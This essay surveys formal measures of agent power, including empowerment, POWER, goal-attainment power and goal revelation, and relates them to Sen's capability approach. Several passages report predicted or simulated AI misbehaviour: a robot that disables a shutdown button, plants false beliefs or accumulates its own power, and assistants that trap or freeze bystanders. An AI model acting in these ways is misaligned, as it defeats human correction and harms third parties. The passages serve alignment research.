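A position of absolute power ranks above almost all others despite these gaps. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery, including any it could have chosen with Veto or Boost. Both kinds of agent in the table would get 1, and no agent could do better in any other position.

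No real agent is likely to have absolute power, but a small loss of control causes only a small loss of expected utility. Suppose an agent can give any outcome it chooses a probability of 0.98, which leaves 0.01 for each of the other two. An agent satisfied by only one outcome gets an expected utility of 0.98, and one satisfied by two gets 0.99. Both agents would exchange Boost for this position. Near-absolute power provides almost all of both kinds of power, so the disagreement about which kind is better hardly matters.

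One exception is the agent that is satisfied by two outcomes, which already gets 1 with Veto and would lose 0.01 by trading it for near-absolute power. Tarsney allows for such exceptions, saying that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or the drawbacks of seeking it are too great.

The strength of the argument therefore depends on the world AI agents will act in. If some of them have a good chance of near-absolute power, we can predict a good deal about them without knowing their goals. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should worry us. If AI agents act in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people come nowhere near absolute power and seeking it is risky, we may be able to predict little about them from his results. He also leaves open whether training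 will give agents goals that are anything like random.

An agent can have absolute power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each of them can bring about any outcome, so they all have absolute power at once. But if they want different toppings and refuse to give way, one of them can be sure of getting the pizza she wants only if the others can't prevent it. When agents' goals conflict, seeking power is therefore likely to involve taking some away from others, though Tarsney leaves the question of exactly when to future work.

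## How do measures of reachable options differ from measures of goal attainment?

POWER depends on which distribution of goals researchers choose, whereas empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and two colleagues introduced in 2005, doesn't use goals. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later senses. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no wine to open, because it prepares them for more situations.

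### Influence in bits

Engineers call anything that carries a signal a channel, and the channel's capacity is the most information it can reliably carry. Empowerment treats the agent's surroundings as a channel. The agent's action A is the signal that goes in, and the state S that its sensors later detect is the signal that comes out. The action carries this much information about the state:

H(S) − H(S | A).

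H(S) is our uncertainty about the later state before we know what the agent did, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and four equally likely states have 2 bits. Empowerment is the largest value of H(S) − H(S | A) across all the mixtures of actions the agent could use.

If chance plays no part, the action settles the later state, so H(S | A) is 0. The agent can then make H(S) largest by spreading its actions evenly over the k states it can reach and tell apart, which gives an empowerment of

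log₂ k.

A robot in a hallway with eight open rooms has eight reachable options, or 3 bits. In a maze where an agent can move one square in any of four directions or stay put, it can reach five squares from an open area (2.32 bits) and three from a corner (1.58 bits).

Chance reduces empowerment. Suppose a visitor can press one of two buttons, each labelled with the door it should open. If the buttons always work, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If each opens the wrong door one time in ten, she has 0.53 bits, and if the wrong door opens half the time, she has none. But if the wrong door always opens, she has 1 bit again, because her choice of button still determines which door opens, and empowerment doesn't depend on whether she wanted that door.

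When chance plays no part, empowerment ranks positions in the same order as Pattanaik and Xu's rule of counting options, since a larger number has a larger logarithm. It therefore shares that rule's problem of ranking three cars that differ only in their paint (1.58 bits) above a choice between a car and a train (1 bit). The ranking reverses if the traveller's sensors can't detect colour, because the three cars then count as one option. So whoever specifies the sensors decides which differences matter, even without specifying a goal.

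Salge and colleagues suggest that empowerment could motivate an agent that has no particular task. The agent would then avoid getting stuck and move towards the middle of a maze. But they warn that it won't seek a state people want it to reach if that state offers little empowerment.

### When more influence helps

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) ask when an agent with more empowerment is better placed to pursue a goal it doesn't yet know. They distinguish "potential" empowerment, the most influence an agent could have from a state, from "effective" empowerment, the influence it has under a particular way of behaving. A hiker on a mountain peak has high potential empowerment because many trails start there, and hikers who take different trails turn that potential into effective empowerment.

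In one small simulated world, an agent starts in a hallway with a key that opens several closed areas. An agent that maximised its potential empowerment picked up the key and then went to the middle of the room, from which it could reach the most places.

They also proved that empowerment guarantees some success when the world has finitely many states. If rewards are drawn at random in a way that favours no state, and the agent chooses whichever of its learned behaviours earns the most, its average reward is at least a fixed multiple of its empowerment.

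That result gives a minimum, so an agent with more empowerment can still do worse. Suppose one agent can go to either of two places with certainty, while another can aim for any of three but reaches its target 80% of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the other two. The first agent has 1 bit of empowerment and the second has 0.66. If the rewards in each place are independent, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the first agent can expect a reward of 0.56 and the second 0.59, because having a third option more than makes up for the misses.

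The guarantee also fails when positions vary continuously. An agent that could park a car in any of a thousand distinguishable positions within a centimetre would have about 10 bits of empowerment, though hardly any goal depends on which of those positions it chooses. Ji and colleagues proved that in such cases empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit to the agent shrinks towards zero, as long as nearby positions have similar rewards. Even with finitely many states, the benefit can be close to zero if the rewards vary mainly with things the agent can't control.

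### Measuring the chance of success

Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, counts the states that an AI agent's action puts out of reach, such as being inside a room after a robot has locked the door and destroyed the key. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and two colleagues proposed in 2020, measures changes in how well the agent could do at a set of extra goals. Designers can penalise the agent for large changes in either. Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that both methods measure what the agent could do, whereas they are concerned with what people can do.

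Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to preserve and increase human power. They cite Sen's capability approach as their inspiration, and object that the empowerment measure has no clear interpretation in terms of people's ability to attain goals. Their robot has a model of how the world works, a list of goals a person might have, and a model of what she would do given each one. It doesn't know or guess what anyone actually wants.

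A goal g is a set of states in which it counts as attained. The person's prospects of attaining g from state s are a number C(s, g), which follows three rules:

- If s is one of the states in g, C(s, g) is 1.
- If s is a final state outside g, C(s, g) is 0.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) is γ times the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′.

The average accounts for what the person would do if she were pursuing g, what other people are likely to do, and what the robot does. Since γ is slightly below 1, C is the probability that she attains the goal, reduced a little for each step of delay. Suppose Ruth wants to get to a library two steps away, and the lift on the way works nine times in ten. With γ at 0.99, C is 0.9 × 0.99², or about 0.88. Heitzig and Potham derive the general shape of these rules from axioms, but admit that they chose this form of discounting because it was the simplest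 that fits.

To combine a person's prospects across goals, they propose that her power is

I = log₂ Σ C(s, g)ᶻ,

where the sum covers every goal on the list and z is a number greater than 1. They show that this is the only form that satisfies seven axioms:

- **Neutrality:** power depends on how attainable the goals are, and not on which goals they are.
- **Increase:** making any goal more attainable increases power.
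- **Independence:** if a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it doesn't affect which situation ranks higher.
- **Unreachable goals:** adding a goal that the person can't attain changes nothing.
- **Reliability:** shifting some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- **Delay:** reducing all the prospects in two situations by the same factor doesn't change which ranks higher.
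- **Composition:** a person's power in two unrelated activities is the sum of her power in each.

The first four axioms let us calculate a number for each goal separately and add these numbers up. With reliability and delay, the number for each goal has to be C raised to a power greater than 1. Composition then requires taking the logarithm of the sum. For example, someone who can enter any of four rooms and have either of two drinks has eight combinations to choose from, and log₂ 8 = log₂ 4 + log₂ 2 = 3.

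A person who can attain any of four goals for certain has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If she instead has a one-half chance of attaining each goal, and z is 2, each contributes 0.5² = 0.25. The sum is 1, so she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, the same as someone who can attain only one goal but is sure to attain it. These examples leave out goals that the person's present state already satisfies. Heitzig and Potham's full definition always includes at least one such goal, which keeps power from falling below zero.

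We can apply the same formula to the visitor with two buttons, assuming that she trusts the labels:

| How often the wrong door opens | Empowerment in bits | Goal-attainment power in bits (z = 2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| One time in ten | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Half the time | 0 | −1 |
| Always | 1 | −∞ |

Measures of reachable options and measures of goal attainment agree when the buttons work, and differ as much as possible when the labels are swapped.

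### What the axioms assume

Reliability is the axiom most open to doubt. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of attaining each of two goals, and then becomes certain to attain one and unable to attain the other. The axiom counts this as a gain in power. But if she doesn't yet know which goal she will want, she succeeds half the time in both cases. With z equal to 1, the formula would rank positions by the average chance of success across the listed goals, much as POWER averages across rewards, so it would rank the two cases equally.

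Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, defend the preference for reliability by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. They think the first choice gives a person more power, and they want the robot to reduce uncertainty. This is plausible if power means determining what happens, but it is less clear that the person with reliable options is better off. The choice of z can also change which of two positions ranks higher. Two certain goals are worth 1 bit, while three goals that a person attains four times in five are worth 1.26 bits when z is 1 and 0.94 bits when z is 2.

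Heitzig and Potham's main argument for setting z at exactly 2 is symmetry. If a person can bring about any of k outcomes, she has log₂ k bits of power. If "nature" instead picks the outcome, each with a 1/k chance whatever she does, they suggest that her power should be −log₂ k bits, which is true only if z is 2.

Neutrality raises the old problem of what counts as one option. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may have many more variations than others. They suggest avoiding choosing which goals to count by treating every possible state as a goal, but then the results depend on how finely the robot's model divides the world into states.

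The formula also counts goals one at a time, while Sen's capability is a set of combinations. If the list contains just two goals, going out to work and looking after the children, a single parent who could do either but not both has 1 bit of power, and so does a parent who could do both. Adding "do both" as a third goal raises the second parent's power to 1.58 bits and leaves the first parent's at 1. So the formula can represent Sen's point, but only if the designers list the combinations as goals.

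### Combining the power of different people

A robot that affects several people needs some way to weigh one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham combine them as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−qI),

where the sum covers everyone and q is a positive number. A person with very little power adds a large amount to the sum, which reduces P. A person with a great deal of power adds almost nothing.

This form again follows from axioms. One requires P to stay the same if someone with unlimited power joins the group, so that the measure concentrates on people who lack power. Another, a standard principle from the economics of inequality, requires P to increase when some power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one, as long as their order doesn't reverse.

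Suppose q is 1 and two people have 1 bit each. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5, so P is 0. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, leaving her with 0 bits, she alone contributes 1 to the sum. P is then below 0, however much power the robot gives the other person. The protection is weaker with three people, because taking one of them from 1 bit to 0 increases P if the robot raises each of the others above 2 bits. A larger q protects people more. When q is 2, no gain to three others can make up for the loss, and when q is 3, no gain to seven others can. As q grows, the ranking comes to depend almost entirely on the least powerful person, which resembles Rawls's concern for the worst-off group.

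Adding people always reduces P unless their power is unlimited. For example, one person with 1 bit of power gives a P of 1, while two such people give a P of 0. We therefore can't use P to compare populations of different sizes without further argument, and Heitzig and Potham expect the approach to face the same population problems as theories of welfare.

### How a robot guided by this measure would behave

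The robot also weighs power now against power later. Heitzig and Potham combine P over time in a way that penalises periods of low power and uncertainty about the future. The robot tends to choose actions that increase the result but doesn't strictly maximise it, because the measure may leave out something important.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version in a small simulated grid. A locked door separated a person from the square she wanted to reach, and the robot did not know which square that was. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

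Their other predictions come from simple mathematical models, one of which concerns how many options the robot would offer. A robot that maximised a person's empowerment would offer as many as possible. Heitzig and Potham's model assumes that people choose the wrong option more often when there are more to choose from. Suppose z is 2 and a person picks the option she wants with probability 7.4/(7.4 + k − 1) when there are k options. The robot would then offer six. She would get what she wants 60 per cent of the time and have 1.09 bits of power. With 50 options, she would succeed only 13 per cent of the time and have −0.22 bits of power, although her empowerment would be 5.6 bits.

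The robot would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person presses the wrong button one time in ten, and failing to confirm takes her back to the original choice. With γ at 0.99, her prospects of getting what she wants are 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once and then obeys. Heitzig and Potham also expect such a robot to make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do.

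A less welcome prediction is that the robot would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because if people depend on its help, destroying it would permanently reduce their power. It would usually leave a pause button working, because the loss from a pause is temporary. In one simulation, a person had 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot disabled the "destroy" button unless it thought she was very unlikely to destroy it. It left the pause button working only if it expected her to press it on fewer than about one step in eleven.

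Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether it is undesirable for the robot to resist being switched off, since it resists only when doing so increases human power according to the measure. But the robot calculates this from its own model, so if it overestimates how much it helps, it will resist in the cases where people have most reason to switch it off. Heitzig and Potham propose making the robot assume that it may break down or turn against human power, which would give it a reason not to let people become too dependent on it.

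They also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about each other if accurate ones would make their goals harder to attain. It might gain more power than it gives, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. So an agent whose only aim is to increase human power can still have reasons to protect itself and gain power of its own.

### Influence that serves no goal

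Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect the two measures through a third. Goal revelation is the amount that an observer could learn about which goal a person has by watching what happens. If a person is equally likely to have any of four goals, and the outcome always shows which, goal revelation is 2 bits. They proved that

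B ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment.

Realised influence is the information that the person's actual behaviour carries about what happens. It can't exceed empowerment, which is the most information that any way of behaving could carry. Goal revelation can't exceed realised influence, because her goal affects the world only through her actions.

B is a minimum that they calculate from goal-attainment power. If people usually attain their goals, and no outcome satisfies two goals at once, an observer can usually guess the goal from the outcome. With N equally likely goals, the observer's guess is wrong with a probability of at most e = 1 − 2ᴵ/N. A standard result in information theory, Fano's inequality, then gives

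B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) is the uncertainty in bits about whether the guess is wrong. They set B to 0 if e is at least as high as the error rate of random guessing.

The chain runs in only one direction, so empowerment can be high without any goal revelation. In one example, a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to act. An assistant can connect her controls either to the doors or to a board of seven switches that don't affect the rooms. With the board connected, she can flip one switch or wait at each step, which gives eight choices per step and 512 possible sequences. With the doors connected, she can enter one of four rooms at one of three times, or never enter any, which gives 13 possible outcomes.

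| What her controls operate | Empowerment in bits | Goal revelation in bits | Chance of entering the room she wants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The switches | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| The doors | 3.70 | 2 | 1 |

An assistant that maximised her empowerment would connect the switches, and she could then never enter a room. Adding more switches or steps would make the difference in empowerment larger. This problem matters in practice because real surroundings contain many more details than people have goals.

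Goal-attainment power gives the sensible answer here only because someone left patterns of switches off the list of goals. If we listed every possible sequence of events as a goal, her power would also be 9 bits with the switches and 3.70 with the doors. In a world without chance, the list of goals accounts for the whole difference between the two measures. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could exploit this by manipulating its own list of goals.

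In their other example, goal revelation is high but the person never succeeds. A person has two possible goals and an interface that brings about the intended one 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise it fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. Suppose someone swaps the connections, so that the interface brings about the other goal whenever it would have brought about the intended one. An observer who knows about the swap can learn just as much about the person's goal from the outcome, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the person's chance of success falls from 90 per cent to zero, and B falls from 0.53 to 0.

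This example assumes that she keeps using the controls as before. If she noticed the swap, she could use the other control, and her chance of success would return to 90 per cent. So measuring goal attainment requires an accurate model of what people know and do, while measuring empowerment does not.

### Why the two comparisons are consistent

A quantity based on goal-attainment power is never larger than empowerment. This may seem odd, because Heitzig and Potham proved what looks like the opposite. They showed that I is at least as large as empowerment for a fully rational person who takes a single action, when every final outcome is listed as a goal and z equals 1.

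The two results concern different numbers. B can't exceed empowerment, and it is usually lower than I. With the buttons that open the wrong door one time in ten, I is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, when z is 1. Empowerment and B are both 0.53 bits, so both results hold. The switches example doesn't contradict Heitzig and Potham's result either, because it has several steps and most of what can happen in it is not on the list of goals.

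Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 starting states, where a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Every outcome was a goal, and z was 1. The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states. The averages were:

| Measure | Average in bits |
|---|---:|
| Goal-attainment power (I) | 1.228 |
| Empowerment | 0.585 |
| Goal revelation | 0.497 |
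| Minimum for goal revelation (B) | 0.274 |

The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in only 57.8 per cent of environments. The state with the highest B had the most goal revelation in 41.8 per cent. The differences were often small, since the state with the highest B had more goal revelation than about 96 per cent of the other states on average. But these environments contained no useless switches or swapped connections, so we should expect the measures to disagree more where either occurs.

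One proposed use of goal revelation is to monitor AI systems after release. Records of what users wanted and what happened can be used to calculate how often users attained their goals and how many of the possible goals a typical outcome satisfied. Suppose there are ten possible goals, users attain theirs 80 per cent of the time, and a typical outcome satisfies two of the ten. A goal picked at random would then be satisfied 20 per cent of the time, and comparing the two rates shows that goal revelation is at least 1.2 bits. If this figure fell over the years, users might be losing influence. An interface that consistently prevented users from attaining their goals would also produce a figure above zero, so anyone using this method should check the success rate too.

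### Raising one person's power among others

An AI assistant usually works for one person in a place that others share. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to a bystander when an assistant helps someone else. The researchers generated 400 layouts of a 25-square grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each tried to reach a target square and got a new target after reaching it.

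The researchers trained one kind of assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach her current target. Neither assistant took the bystander into account. The researchers estimated the bystander's empowerment over three steps, and counted her as disempowered if she had less than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened, with 100 layouts in each row.

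| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants that could only push boxes harmed the bystander by pushing boxes towards her target and then standing on the target for the rest of the run. Others built a narrow gap out of boxes and blocked it themselves. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so whenever she tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant serving the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant increasing the user's empowerment calculates that empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it has less reason to stop her.

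Assistants trained to help with a known goal harmed bystanders even more often than those trained to increase empowerment, although the difference was statistically significant only for the two kinds of assistant that could move any box. Assistants that could do more did not always do more harm. Since the layouts were the same for both kinds of training, this suggests that the harm comes largely from what the assistant is trying to do.

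The percentages are weak evidence about real assistants. The layout generator placed boxes to trap the user at the start, which gave the assistant something to fix. The bystander followed a fixed method and never learned to avoid the assistant. The results also depend on the comparison with an assistant that moves boxes at random. In some layouts, the bystander started out trapped in a corner and the assistant left her there. She counted as disempowered because the random assistant would sometimes have freed her.

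Measures such as relative reachability could miss some of this harm. Yang and colleagues point out that a state can remain reachable even if the bystander's actions no longer affect whether it comes about. For example, if the assistant decides when a door opens and closes, the door being open is still a reachable state, but the bystander has lost control over it.

Another assistant was trained to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, using a separate set of 110 layouts in which people needed a key to enter their target. An assistant working only for the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached her targets significantly less often.

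A simple sum can still favour someone who already has more power. Suppose that an action would raise the user from 4 bits to 6 and reduce the bystander from 2 bits to 1. The sum rises from 6 to 7, so an assistant maximising it would take the action. Combining the same figures with Heitzig and Potham's formula, with q set to 1, lowers P from 1.68 to 0.96, so their robot would tend not to take it. The user, who may be paying for the robot, would then get less help than from an assistant that worked only for her.

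## Does the argument about conversion carry over to AI agents?

Sen compared people like Ruth and Karl to find out what a just society should equalise. But his core claim applies to anyone, or anything, that uses means to reach ends. What an agent can achieve depends on both its means and what it can do with them.

Both debates can therefore use the same framework, in which conversion factors determine which options an agent's resources make available, and goals or values determine how good those options are.

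| Link | In the debate about justice | In AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Income, legal rights, a bicycle | Money, energy, computing time |
| Conversion | Bodies, learned abilities, customs, climate, public facilities | Skill, network access, the surrounding world |
| Option set | Combinations of functionings | States, or probabilities of outcomes, that the agent can bring about |
| Value | What people have reason to value | Reward, utility or success across many possible goals |

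Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, writes the last two links in a form that fits both columns. Each thing a person can do is a function f that changes the world from w to f(w). If C contains everything she can do, including sequences of steps, her position is worth

V(w) = max v(f(w)), over every f in C,

where v is the value she gets from a state of the world. Two men with equal incomes who are both at home drinking coffee have the same v. If they want to see a film a mile away and only one of them can easily get there, his V is higher. If the town adds a bus line, the gain to each resident is the increase in their V, which may be large for someone without a car and almost nothing for someone with one.

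V has the same form as the best attainable value in the formula for POWER. The main difference is that Parikh uses the person's own values, while POWER averages over many possible goals.

People who use AI systems also have conversion factors. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of AI models' advice, treats advice as one more resource. Each scenario specifies the user's circumstances, such as her health, her literacy, the law and who has power over her. The test checks whether the model recognises these circumstances and gives advice that she can act on.

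### When a resource count gets the order right

Counting resources ranks holders correctly if they all convert alike, because whoever holds more can then attain more. The count can also be right when they convert differently, as long as their holdings differ by more than their conversion does. Suppose that one agent does c₁ units of work with each hour of computing time and another does c₂. With m₁ and m₂ hours, the first does more work exactly when

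m₁/m₂ > c₂/c₁.

If the second agent is three times as efficient, the first needs more than three times as many hours to get more done. Counting hours therefore ranks them correctly when the first has 1,000 hours and the second has 100, but not when the first has only 200. If they have equal hours, the count is a tie, which is wrong if their efficiency differs at all.

Sen's examples and the experiments that gave AI agents identical hardware both hold resources equal, which is the hardest case for a resource count. They are good evidence that conversion matters, but they don't show that a resource count would be wrong when comparing a data centre with a laptop.

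A single rate of conversion is also a simplification, since Ruth is as good as Karl at turning money into nourishment but worse at turning it into mobility. And no amount of extra computing time will help an agent that can't write the programs to use it. So anyone who relies on a resource count needs at least a rough idea of how much the holders differ in their ability to convert resources.

### Whose skill does each measure count?

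For an AI agent, conversion depends partly on the agent's own skill and partly on its surroundings. Nussbaum makes a similar distinction in people, which *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) applies to technology. "Internal capabilities" are traits and abilities that a person has trained or developed. "Combined capabilities" are the freedoms she gets from those abilities together with her political, social and economic surroundings. An AI model's skill is like an internal capability, and what it can attain in a particular setting is like a combined capability.

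POWER measures an agent's surroundings but not its skill, because it assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy. Suppose an agent has ten options, each with an independent random value between 0 and 1. Its POWER is 0.91 however well it chooses, because that is what a perfect chooser can expect. An agent that picks at random can expect 0.5, the same as if it had only one option. An agent that finds the best option half the time and otherwise picks at random can expect 0.70, which is between what a perfect chooser can expect from two options (0.67) and from three (0.75).

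Turner and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix. There is a policy under which you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a "suboptimal" version of POWER, which replaces the best possible policy for each goal with, roughly, the best one the agent knows about.

In their example, an agent has an astronomical number of actions. At the start, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to state 1 and the other half to state 2. On the right, one action leads to state 3, one leads to state 4, and all the rest lead to state 5. The agent stays for good in whichever numbered state it reaches. If the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the average reward that the agent can expect is:

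| What the agent knows | At the start | On the left | On the right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everything except how to reach states 3 and 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Everything | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Ordinary POWER, in the bottom row, is higher for the right position than for the left, but the left is better for an agent that has not found the two rare actions. Skill can therefore change which position gives an agent more power, as well as how much power it has. However, to use the suboptimal version of POWER, researchers have to know what the agent knows, which is difficult for a system that nobody has built yet.

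Tarsney avoids the lottery problem differently, by assigning probabilities to an agent's options according to the information it has. Buying a ticket is then an option with a tiny chance of winning, and learning the winning number would add a much better option. Under this measure, an agent also gains power by getting better at reasoning from the evidence it already has. But Tarsney assumes that the agent always chooses the best of its options, so the measure doesn't count mistakes in choosing.

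Empowerment doesn't count skill either. It is calculated from whatever behaviour would carry the most information, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe as a device for scoring a state, not a model of what the person will do. Effective empowerment uses the person's actual behaviour, but it can penalise skill. An expert who always takes the same best action in a given situation scores zero there because her actions don't vary, while someone who presses buttons at random may score higher.

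Goal-attainment power does take skill into account, because it relies on a model of how the person would pursue each goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot could model a person as acting partly from habit and partly by deliberate choice. Her habits, and her beliefs about what others will do, would reflect social norms. A number would represent how reliably she picks the better action. It could vary between situations, which would give the robot a reason to steer her towards situations where she chooses well. Together, the models of the person and her environment cover all the main kinds of conversion factor.

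If the robot overestimates how well a person can use a complicated machine, it will also overestimate her power. Heitzig and Potham warn that inaccurate but convenient models could lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour.

### Dividing twelve units

The model matters most when a robot has resources to share out. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that divides resources between two people, and assume that the same function f(m) gives the power either person gets from m units. The robot then generally prefers an equal split, unless each extra unit adds much more power than the one before.

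The following calculation is not theirs. It uses their formula for combined power, P, with the inequality parameter q set to 1, but lets the two people convert differently. Suppose there are 12 units, and that Karl gains 1 bit of power from each unit while Ruth gains 0.5. If Karl gets x units, then

P = −log₂(2^(−x) + 2^(−(12 − x)/2)).

This is highest when x is 14/3, or about 4.67.

| Aim of the division | Karl's units | Ruth's units | Karl's bits | Ruth's bits | P |
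|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal resources | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2.83 |
| Equal power | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Highest P | 4.67 | 7.33 | 4.67 | 3.67 | 3.08 |
| Largest total of bits | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0.00 |

A robot that maximised the total would give everything to Karl, much as a utilitarian would favour the pleasure-wizard. Under Heitzig and Potham's formula, Ruth gets more than half the units because she converts them badly. She still ends up with 1 bit less than Karl, since each bit takes twice as many units to give to her. At these conversion rates, the difference at the best division is always 1/q bits, so a larger q brings the two closer to equal power.

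But the formula helps Ruth only if the robot knows how many bits she gains per unit. If it assumed that she gained 1 bit per unit, as Karl does, it would divide the units equally and expect P to be 5. P would actually be 2.83, because Ruth would have 3 bits instead of the expected 6. Sen found the same mistake in Rawls's index, but here it is in the robot's model rather than in the measure.

If the robot could instead raise Ruth's conversion rate to Karl's, for example by fitting ramps, equal shares of the 12 units would give each of them 6 bits. At her old rate, no division of the units would bring both of them close to 6 bits.

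### What people are owed and what an agent will do

Sen was asking what people can claim from their society, whereas AI researchers often want to predict what an agent will do. They can do that without deciding whether an agent that uses computing time badly deserves more of it, or settling the disputes about expensive tastes, stigma and who should pay.

The more worrying error is also different for AI agents. A government that looks only at income will overlook people who can do less than most others with the same income, while a safety researcher who counts only chips may overlook an agent that can do more than expected with the chips it has.

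Conversion still matters for prediction, even without any claim about justice. The agent that doesn't know how to reach states 3 and 4 will choose the best of the other three states. Two of those are on the left, so with random rewards it goes left two times in three. An agent that knew how to reach all five states would go right three times in five. Someone who used ordinary POWER to predict the first agent's choice would therefore wrongly expect it to go right more often than left.

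Heitzig and Potham's aim is closer to Sen's. They start from a duty to empower people, especially those with little power, and argue that several moral theories support this duty. The moral part of Sen's argument applies quite directly to their robot, because the robot's choices affect how much people can do. But that part of the argument gives no reason to equalise the power of AI agents themselves.

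### Options that nobody should have

Most capability theorists would leave out harmful functionings, such as Ratti and Graves's example of being able to become a hitman. POWER and goal-attainment power allow goals of any kind, so they are suited to estimating how dangerous an agent could be.

Neutrality looks more like a defect in a robot that is supposed to help people. Under the neutrality axiom, being able to become a hitman counts for as much as being able to see a doctor. Heitzig and Potham accept this partly because a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile and because an AI system would need a deep understanding of the world to apply it.

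The formula for combining different people's power partly makes up for the lack of a list. Suppose two people can each attain two goals, so each has 1 bit of power and P is 0. A gun would let one of them attain a third goal, raising his power to 1.58 bits, but would reduce the other's to 0 bits. P would fall to −0.42, so the robot would tend not to provide the gun. P falls because of what the victim loses, so no one has to judge the goal itself.

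It wouldn't reject every harmful option. If the robot's model doesn't record whether people are in pain, an action that hurts someone but leaves her other goals attainable won't reduce her measured power.

### When one agent's gain is another's loss

The gun reduces the victim's power without changing her possessions or abilities. Parikh thinks writers on the capability approach have paid too little attention to such effects, and illustrates them with a car sale. Sona paid $500 for a car and offers it to Ravi for $600. It is worth $900 to him, so if he buys it, he gains $300 and she gains $100.

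Now suppose that Ravi gets a gun and threatens Sona unless she gives him the car. Refusing would be worse for her than losing the car, so she hands it over. He gains $900 and she loses $500. The total gain is $400, the same as in the original sale, so the threat only moves $600 from Sona to Ravi. Parikh adds that the law can restore the sale by setting a punishment that makes the threat worth less to Ravi than the $300 he would gain by buying the car.

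Sona's own resources and skills are the same before and after Ravi gets the gun, so we can't work out what she is able to do from these alone. Her conversion factors include what other people can do to her. Sen partly allowed for this by including crime among the social conditions that affect conversion. But a crime rate is a background condition, while Ravi chooses his threat based on what he expects Sona to do.

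AI agents can reduce other people's options without threatening anyone. Yang and colleagues imagine a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, making it harder for everyone else to arrange their work. They also prove a condition under which such losses add up. Suppose an assistant takes five more actions that harm a bystander than a comparison assistant would, and each reduces her empowerment by at least 0.4 bits over time. If she gains less than 2 bits in total from everything else the assistant does, she ends up with less empowerment than she would have had with the other assistant.

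POWER treats everyone else as part of a fixed environment. If we used it to score two rivals separately, both could get high scores for outcomes only one of them can have. Heitzig and Potham include a model of how other people behave, but they leave people's influence on one another's power to future research. This gap is serious if we want to know how power would be divided between people and AI agents, because each side's options depend on what the other can do.

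### When skill changes faster than holdings

For people, conversion is often the slowest part of the chain to change. A disability may last a lifetime, and a town may take years to fit ramps, but someone can lose her income in a day. An AI agent, however, may gain skill while its holdings stay the same. In the example from Turner and colleagues, the agent's expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.83 as it learns how its environment works, though it acquires nothing and the environment doesn't change.

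A resource count is harder to keep accurate as a proxy for what AI agents can do, because their efficiency can change quickly. Suppose a regulator finds in January that two agents are equally efficient, and that one has 100 hours of computing time a day and the other has 300. By June, the first agent has become four times as efficient. It can now do as much as the other could with 400 hours, but the regulator's records still show 100 and 300. An estimate of what disability costs a household may stay useful for several years because the conversion factors behind it change slowly, but an estimate of what an AI agent can do with its hardware has to be updated with new tests each time the agent's skill improves.

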